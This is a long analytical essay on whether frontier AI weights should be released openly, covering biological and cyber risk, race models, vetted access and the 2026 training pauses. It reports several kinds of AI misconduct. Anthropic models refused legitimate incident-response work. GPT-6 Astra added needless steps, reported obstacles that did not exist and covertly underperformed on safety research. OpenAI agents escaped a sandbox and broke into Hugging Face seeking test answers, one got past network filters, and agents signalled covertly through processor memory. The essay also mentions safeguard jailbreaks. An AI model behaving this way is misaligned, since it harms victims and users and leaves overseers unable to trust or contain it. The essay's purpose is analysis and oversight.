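In biology, wide access may help attackers more than defenders. A virus that spreads from person to person can cause an outbreak after a single release. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending people against it would take years even if everything went well. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Designing a vaccine was quick, but testing it on tens of thousands of people, manufacturing it and injecting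 it took much longer, and AI helps less with those steps.

People planning a biological attack also face slow steps, because they need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, whereas a hacker needs only a computer. Some defences, such as masks and better ventilation, work against many germs, so governments could put them in place before an attack. These points make Amodei's asymmetry less certain, and he says that testing should settle the question. But they do little to support wide access, because giving everyone a chatbot doesn't put these defences in place.

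### More holders, more attempts

How good a defence has to be depends on how many people might attack. If *p* is now the chance that a given holder makes a catastrophic attempt in a year, the formula for Bostrom's button, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, roughly estimates the chance that at least one of the *N* holders does.

Suppose five organisations hold a dangerous AI system, and *p*, the chance that a given holder makes an attempt in a year, is 0.001 for each. The chance that at least one of them makes an attempt is then about 0.5% a year. If 10,000 people hold it instead, each a hundred times less likely to make an attempt, the yearly chance rises to about 9.5%, because there are two thousand times as many holders.

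If defences stop a fraction *s* of attempts, *p* in the formula becomes *p*(1 − *s*). The last column shows the fraction they must stop to bring the yearly chance of a successful attempt down to 0.5%.

| Holders | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one attempt | Attempts that defences must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.5% | None |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 9.5% | About 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | Over 99.99% | About 99.95% |

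If 10,000 people have access, defences can miss one attempt in 20. If a million have access, there would be about ten attempts a year, and defences could miss only one in 2,000 to keep successful attacks equally rare.

These probabilities are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the figure chosen for the small group. If the five organisations were ruthless governments with a 2% chance each, the combined chance would be about 9.6%, slightly higher than for the 10,000 ordinary holders. Someone who fears those five more than the public could therefore accept the formula and still want wide access.

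The formula also treats everyone with access as equally dangerous, but a few people probably account for most of the risk. Howard expects determined attackers to steal or buy access whatever the rules are. If they already have the system, giving it to a million harmless people adds little risk. Attempts also aren't fully independent, because one successful attacker can show others how to do it.

The formula treats defences as fixed, which is perhaps its biggest omission. Supporters of wide access argue that most new holders would be defenders, so a larger *N* would also raise *s*. That may be true, but the improvement has to be large. When the number of holders grows from 10,000 to a million, the risk stays the same only if the share of attempts that get through falls to a hundredth of what it was.

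Asking whether at least one attempt succeeds makes sense for a pandemic but less sense for hacking, where attackers succeed every day and the total damage matters more.

### When every holder means well

Someone who has an advanced AI model can also do great harm by misjudging what would be good for the world. Suppose that several laboratories have each built a model whose weights would do more harm than good if published. All of them care only about the common good, and each honestly estimates what publishing would do. Some will overestimate the benefits, and a harmful model will be released if even one laboratory wrongly concludes that it should publish. Whether this happens therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate.

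Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one version of their model, an action would do one unit of harm, and people's errors in judging its value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty people it is about 97%. The chance rises because it takes only one person who overestimates the action's value enough, and a larger group's highest estimate is further off even though its average estimate tends to be more accurate.

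Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. The *Progressive*, an American magazine, is a less clear case. Its staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, much as Howard fears for AI. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

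The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less willing to do so. They can talk to the others first or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In another version of the model, when four people could each act, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one unit.

A laboratory following this advice might ask why none of its rivals had published an AI model as strong as its own. It would learn less from the answer than it would in the theoretical model, because closed laboratories also make money by keeping their weights private, whether or not they think publishing is dangerous.

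The curse works the other way when any one of several people can block something. If a law required ten agencies to approve every open release, the most fearful agency would decide, and too few useful models would come out. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not bear out their principle. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every bold decision, but a weaker reason to ignore it for published weights, which nobody can take back if releasing them proves to be a mistake.

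### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, both the attacker and the defenders used advanced AI. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release did much of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

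The company had some warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity from the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff took the service offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

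Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), suggests that the agents broke into the company because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to their test. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An employee who worked on the investigation noticed that whenever the AI gave the company's cloud service a destructive command, the result was only simulated. The agents also got into accounts at other companies' services, though OpenAI found nothing else as serious.

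Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring helped spot the intrusion. By 16 July the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and told the public, but it still didn't know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public the day after.

Hugging Face's staff needed an AI to read the attacker's commands, but the safeguards of Anthropic's closed models got in the way. Forlini reports that both Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company.

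Supporters of open weights can cite the usefulness of GLM-5.2 in this case. They can also point out that a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, because the attacking models belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed.

GLM-5.2 did its work despite being weaker than the models it was investigating. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of testing, but still months behind the best closed models. This suggests that defenders can do some useful work without the best AI, though the attackers had already got in by the time GLM-5.2 was reading the records.

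People who favour restriction can point out that the attack came from models without their usual safeguards, and that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards too. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It was also able to trace the attack in its own records and tell the victim, which a criminal running a downloaded model would have had no reason to do. The refusals might be easier to fix than the release of a dangerous model. By May, Anthropic was letting security professionals apply to use its models without certain safeguards, although a company under attack over a weekend may not have time to apply.

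Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems right, because one incident shows that a defender may need a tool nobody else can switch off, but not how many attackers would benefit from the same tool. The models in this case also did something their developer had not intended, so nobody was misusing AI.

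### Flaws are quicker to find than to repair

A larger trial of AI in defence began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The aim was to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla had found 22 in an earlier version with an earlier model, and that Mozilla executive Bobby Holley wrote that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively".

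Volunteers who maintain free software had a harder time fixing flaws. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75 by late May. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The number of repairs was low partly because the scanning effort was new and some repairs go unannounced, but Anthropic accepted that slow repair was a real problem.

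The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A later check by the security company VulnCheck suggests that the project's newness does not fully explain the slow repairs. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's public list showed 202 repairs.

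Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix over 1,000 flaws in official systems. AI clearly helps defenders who have the staff and authority to act on what it finds. Other defenders may mainly get a longer list of problems from a stronger model, and attackers with a similar model can find the same problems.

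Limiting the strongest model to a few organisations gives them a head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, still a tiny share of those with something to protect. But many people benefit without using the model, because anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes. This weakens the claim that a few companies cannot protect everyone without refuting it, since no software company will replace a clinic's old server or change its receptionist's password.

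Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is worried about weaknesses like those. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blames organisations that have spent decades "doing tech on the cheap". He says AI lets attackers find and use old weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, though it has not invented new ways to attack. In April he had said that tools like Mythos could be a net benefit to defenders if properly secured, so he appears to think that whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on what organisations do next.

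### What the December hacking test adds

The tools attackers could use have since improved a great deal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute and a security firm spent five months building, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours for about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time.

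In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI thinks the December results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal.

Real companies would be harder to attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats:

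- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- A mistake in the setup let the models start from a better position than the institute intended.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

The test also covered only attack. Nobody gave a defender the same model and a week to repair the network first, so we can't tell from the result which side gains more from such models. It does show that skilled attacks are becoming cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168, so a criminal could in principle try a thousand networks for $168,000 and profit from a single large ransom, while defenders would have to protect all thousand.

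Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into the networks of some British organisations on their own. He expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027. Haigh advises organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days, but they still have to wait if a volunteer takes two weeks to write the fix.

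In software, then, there is a reasonable case for giving defenders the strongest models first and everyone else access later. The delay helps only if people use it to fix vulnerable software. The UK institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking through most of 2025, and that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. If the gap keeps shrinking and repairs stay slow, the head start will help defenders less with each new model.

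### What models add to biological risk

There is less evidence about biology, partly because researchers can't let people try to make a weapon to see whether AI helps. They test separate skills instead. At the end of 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of tests by the British institute. AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped people without expert training succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before.

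The laboratory result matters more, because a lack of practical skill was supposed to be one of the things holding attackers back. But succeeding at a laboratory task is far from producing a weapon, which would require an attacker to get many steps right without being noticed.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help, but it is still concerning because today's best downloadable models are probably more capable in general than the closed models the companies were worried about.

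Safeguards are imperfect on both kinds of model. The British institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though finding a general method took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, to stop refusing and offer help with biological and chemical weapons. This shows that the refusals were weak, but it doesn't establish whether the advice would have worked.

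It is still uncertain how much AI has increased the danger so far, and clearer evidence may come only when somebody attempts an attack. Alexander expects small attacks to give warning of larger ones, but in Amodei's scenario the first attack could cause a pandemic. That makes it reasonable to demand stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model with advanced biological skills than before releasing one that is good at finding software flaws.

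Restricting access would probably also hurt defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, but a much smaller group of vaccine makers, health agencies and laboratories does the specialised work of preparing for a pandemic. Developers could check their credentials and give them the strongest models, and everyone else could still get the vaccines. Restriction would mainly hurt good researchers whom a developer in San Francisco doesn't know how to vet, or whose government it doesn't trust.

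## Does openness help safety research more than it speeds the race?

Copying a flawed AI system lets more people look for a way to fix it, though copying alone does not fix it. It also lets more people work on making AI more powerful, and it helps weaker developers catch up with the leader. Wide access makes the control problem easier only if it speeds up safety work more than it shortens the time available for that work.

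### Why outsiders might see what insiders miss

Openness might speed up work on both safety and capability, so the two effects may cancel out. Bostrom observes that when a laboratory keeps its system secret, outside experts cannot help make it safer or more capable.

Bostrom suggests that openness might help safety more than capability, because people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. A team that overrates its model's programming finds out when the code fails to run, but if it overrates the model's safety, it may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders are less likely to share the team's optimism. Bostrom compares this with the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, between flu researchers and epidemiologists, who work in a neighbouring field.

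OpenAI made mistakes of this kind in 2026. In June its staff saw no need to stop the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. In September another of its agents reached the public internet during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen. Outsiders might have doubted that assumption, but downloading the model would not have helped them test it, because the gap was in OpenAI's network. They would have needed to see inside the company.

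Bostrom also points out that safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from safe AI, including people who paid nothing towards it, so a company has less reason to spend money on safety than on a better product. Outsiders have less to gain from the product, so they may put more of their effort into safety.

Bostrom sees weaknesses in the argument that openness helps safety research more than it speeds the race. Some outsiders will prefer to make AI more capable, because that work is more fun or shows off their skill better. Safety researchers already tend to publish their work, so more openness may mainly release capability research. And if a developer cares unusually strongly about safety, letting others in could dilute its safety efforts, although Bostrom notes that most groups will think they are unusually committed to safety.

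### How much research needs the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned well-known open models. They found 258, including a few duplicates, that needed the models' weights. Of the eight ways they found that researchers use models, five, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, were possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly required them too, because companies' services offer only limited versions of both. Prompting, which means sending a model questions and studying its answers, did not require the weights, and researchers did little else in the 137 papers that used closed models.

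About 27% of the 258 papers examined a model's internals, which is the use closest to safety research. In one, small changes to a single layer made a model give harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers used their knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

But 67% of the papers involved fine-tuning, often to make a model better at a particular task. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, trained open models on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. The sample leaves out papers that do not name a model in the title or abstract, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, nothing in it suggests that researchers use open weights mainly for safety.

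Counts of safety research are rougher. *Position* (2025) argues that leading laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their models. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used relatives of Meta's LLaMA. The studies tested attacks, developed defences or examined the models' inner workings, and several of the resulting tools later worked on closed frontier models. This supports publishing some models' weights but weakens the case for publishing those of the strongest models, since much of the work can start on a small one.

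Use of open weights has grown since then. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines 21 million scientific articles published up to June 2026. Among papers that used only one family of language models, 44% used an open-weight family in 2026. That figure covers every science, though, so it includes work unrelated to the control problem.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared the answers of many downloadable models, using another downloadable model to judge whether they were safe. Google's Gemma models became safer with size, but the Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models became less safe. Two versions of Qwen3-Next also differed greatly in safety although they shared a base model. So neither size nor the base model guarantees safety, but it is hard to say what does because developers use different training methods. Researchers could in principle collect such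 answers through a paid service, but they would still need to know each model's size and base model, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

Settling the dispute over whether models pass on hidden traits, such as the fondness for cats, depends more directly on access to weights. By training the same model in different ways, researchers can test the 2026 paper's claim that LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning, is responsible. Companies that sell fine-tuning reveal little or nothing about how they do it, as Miller and colleagues note, so a paying customer could not run a reliable comparison.

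*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls closed models generally unsuitable for research that compares models or interprets their internals. If a developer retires a closed model, outside researchers can also no longer repeat experiments on it. Independent researchers who download a model's weights can check the developer's claims for as long as they keep the file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open release, but concedes that repeating the training would also require the data and code.

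*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that open models are easier to study for safety, though their abilities are slightly out of date. A lag of a few months hardly matters for most questions. But if a new kind of deception first appears in the strongest closed model, outsiders who rely on open weights may be unable to study it until an open model develops the same fault.

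### What vetted access could replace

A developer can let selected researchers study a closed model closely without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access, from sending a model questions to examining its weights, and adds a separate kind that covers training data, logs and company documents. Compared with downloading an open model, deep access of this sort has both gaps and advantages:

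| What a researcher wants to do | Ordinary paid service | Downloaded open weights | Deep vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and grade the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune by a method of their own | Rarely | Yes | If the developer agrees |
| Examine the model's internal calculations | Rarely | Yes | If the developer agrees |
| Read training records and internal test results | No | Rarely | If the developer agrees |
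| Study the strongest closed models | From outside only | No | Yes, even before release |
| Repeat an experiment years later | While the service lasts | Yes | While the developer agrees |

The technical obstacles seem manageable. Someone who can see enough of a model's internal calculations might be able to reconstruct parts of it, or even its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing that risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers and having researchers work through a special service or on site. These arrangements would allow most of the experiments that now require downloading the weights.

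Getting the developer to agree is harder. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described access to models' internals as "highly limited", and outsiders' access of any kind depended on the developer. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to do this. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

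Vetted researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company that could end their access. After two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI's agents, a commenter on *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse future access. This is one reader's complaint, but it matters for Bostrom's argument about wishful thinking, because outsiders can correct a company's optimism only if they are free to disagree with it. A company that chooses its own examiners may prefer ones who won't disagree. A law could require companies to give examiners access and let them publish without permission, except for details that would help an attacker.

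Vetted access could therefore give established research groups much of what they get from open weights, along with information that the weights don't reveal. It would be less useful to a student in Nairobi who has an unusual idea but no contacts at AI companies in San Francisco.

### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom weighs these benefits against the danger that a leader with close rivals could not pause without losing its lead. He imagines that some of the work on controlling an AI has to wait until the AI is nearly finished, and that designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this and stay well ahead. If the nearest rival is two months behind, it will catch up four months before the controls are ready, and may switch on its own system without controls. Knowing this, the leader may skip the work as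 well. Having more competitors close behind also makes it more likely that at least one resembles Dr Amoral, and harder to get them all to agree to wait.

In a close race, the leader might also have to give up a system that is safe but slower. Suppose a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while and use the time to find a more efficient way of making AI safe, or to help negotiate a worldwide ban on the unsafe version. A developer with a close rival would need about a hundred times that rival's computing power just to keep up.

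By late 2026, many leads were already shorter than Bostrom's six months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A laboratory that stopped for six months would therefore probably lose its lead to another American company, most likely one with a closed model, so banning open weights would not give it enough time to pause.

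### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model, which they published in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more to the result than taking risks.
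- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choices.

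In a race between two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the chance of disaster in those wins rises by 0.01, so it also loses 0.005. At full safety (*s* = 1), the gain is twice the loss, so the team cuts. Both teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although neither team wants one.

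More information makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3. Its safety therefore averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The lead averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

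For any number of teams, the chance of disaster is:

- 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if nobody knows any team's capability
- 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if each team knows only its own
- 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if everyone knows everyone's

These formulas hold while *μ* is small enough that the teams still have a reason to cut corners whatever their capabilities. For larger values, Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas, which supply some of the figures here (all with *μ* = 1):

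| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but if *μ* is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

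Openness could change all four quantities in the model. It could add teams, bring their capabilities closer together and show them how close their rivals are, all of which tend to raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, and lower enmity reduces the risk a good deal. When each team knows its own capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are only slightly more dangerous than two teams with an enmity of 1.

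The model leaves out better safety research, the main benefit that supporters of openness expect, but it is easy to add. If outsiders found a way to halve the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*. With five hostile teams that each know their own capability, the risk would fall from 83% to 67%, the same as with two such teams and no outside research. So if openness increased the number of teams from two to five, outside research would have to halve the speed given up for each unit of safety to keep the risk from rising.

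These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race in which the first powerful AI decides everything and teams choose their safety level only once. Real laboratories release one model after another and can become more careful after an accident. But the information available in 2026 looks more like that in the dangerous versions of the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought at the time that real teams knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now compare scores on public tests, and anyone can look up the leader's margin within days.

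### Using a model is easier than building its successor

In 2015 Alexander feared that openness could let almost anyone join the race, because he had not foreseen how much compute a frontier laboratory would need. He now writes on Astral Codex Ten that people can use today's open-weight models "but not improve upon" them.

This correction removes much of the reason for the original fear. If a million people download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the number of teams in the race barely changes, because hardly any of them could train its successor. Bostrom partly foresaw this in 2017, when he argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, computing power would matter more, and influence would follow existing wealth and political power more closely.

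However, Alexander overstates this. The chemists at Ohio State did improve on the models they downloaded, though only in one field. A company with a large data centre can also save part of the cost of joining the race by starting from somebody else's weights instead of training a model from scratch. Open weights therefore help the second tier of developers much more than they help hobbyists.

His correction may also become less true as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of that work to its own systems, and Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that goes into them. Open models have begun to do similar work. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a tiny model based on its own architecture. A strong open model could make up for a shortage of good researchers at a developer that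 has plenty of chips. Developers would still need the chips, so the number of serious competitors might grow by only a handful, but that is a large increase if there are only five to begin with.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite this competition, leading laboratories paused in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first halt, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also held back much of its other work on its strongest models until it could move that work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. A pause can therefore slow capability work while safety research continues.

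The next one began on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent looked for other ways to search and eventually reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network's filters. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all training and testing of its most capable models.

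Training restarted on 1 October without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents now practise in an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI had other agents attack this setup, and they found ways to escape their isolated machines and to signal to one another through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses behind the escapes and now monitors for attempts to collaborate.

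The pause gave OpenAI time to improve containment, but eleven days is far too short for Bostrom's six months of control work. It also used up little of the lead over open models, which was 93 days in early December by Raschka's measure. OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet, so the new rule is only a mild test of whether a company will accept a slower but safer system.

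Anthropic has planned a longer delay, putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". The company has also stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed making part of this compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals. They include making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study it first. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, one of the sceptics quoted in Scientific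 American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, has dismissed the talk of self-improving AI as a "hype train".

Suppose that a laboratory produces a new generation of models every six months, and that each wait under such a rule delays the next generation by the full 90 days. A rival that doesn't wait would gain about three months per generation, which could erase a three-month lead in one generation and a year's lead in four. The real loss would be smaller, because the laboratory could keep using its older models for research while it waited. Other American laboratories would have to wait too, so none would fall behind another by obeying the law.

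The benefit would also build up slowly, because it would take about four 90-day waits to gain one year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the United States' lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, so the country has more room to slow down. Representative Greg Casar calls Amodei's plan insufficient and wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

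It is hard to tell how much open models add to the pressure against pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so a strong open model doesn't rule out delays of a few weeks. The two companies' closest competitors are other companies with closed models. A closed Chinese model would worry Amodei as much as an open one, since he rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

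Progress on some open models may even slow when the leaders slow down. If their developers rely heavily on training with the outputs of American models, they will have less to learn from while Anthropic holds back new releases. This practice, called distillation, is what Amodei wants to stop. In that case, part of the competitive pressure on the leaders comes from open models trained on the outputs of the leaders' own products.

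Longer waits would be harder to sustain. Customers can switch to an open model while a closed developer waits, and an American law would not bind Moonshot. If an open model became good enough to do AI research, a laboratory abroad with enough chips could start using it the day its weights were released, while an American company spent 90 days studying a similar model of its own.

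## Is there a safe design, and would it survive release?

More time for safety work helps only if developers can use it to build systems that behave as intended. If they then release the weights, the systems also have to stay safe in other people's hands. Companies with closed models have had the best chance to get the behavior they intend, because they can watch their models in use and retrain them when something goes wrong.

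### How well closed developers control their models

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was strangely unhelpful with safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, recounts that one project got nowhere for days until the researchers switched to another model. (The project was about how models sabotage work.)

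OpenAI investigated with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Names and comments in the code presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. The company published the results in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

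Astra sometimes refused openly, but that explains little of the difference. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), reports how the gap changed as OpenAI left out more of the runs:

| Runs that OpenAI counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
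| Also without runs where its reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that Astra does worse work when it has doubts about a task, even if it never mentions them to the user. Many safety tasks look dubious out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that researchers can improve the monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically holding back safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Excessive caution is less worrying than sabotage, but the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

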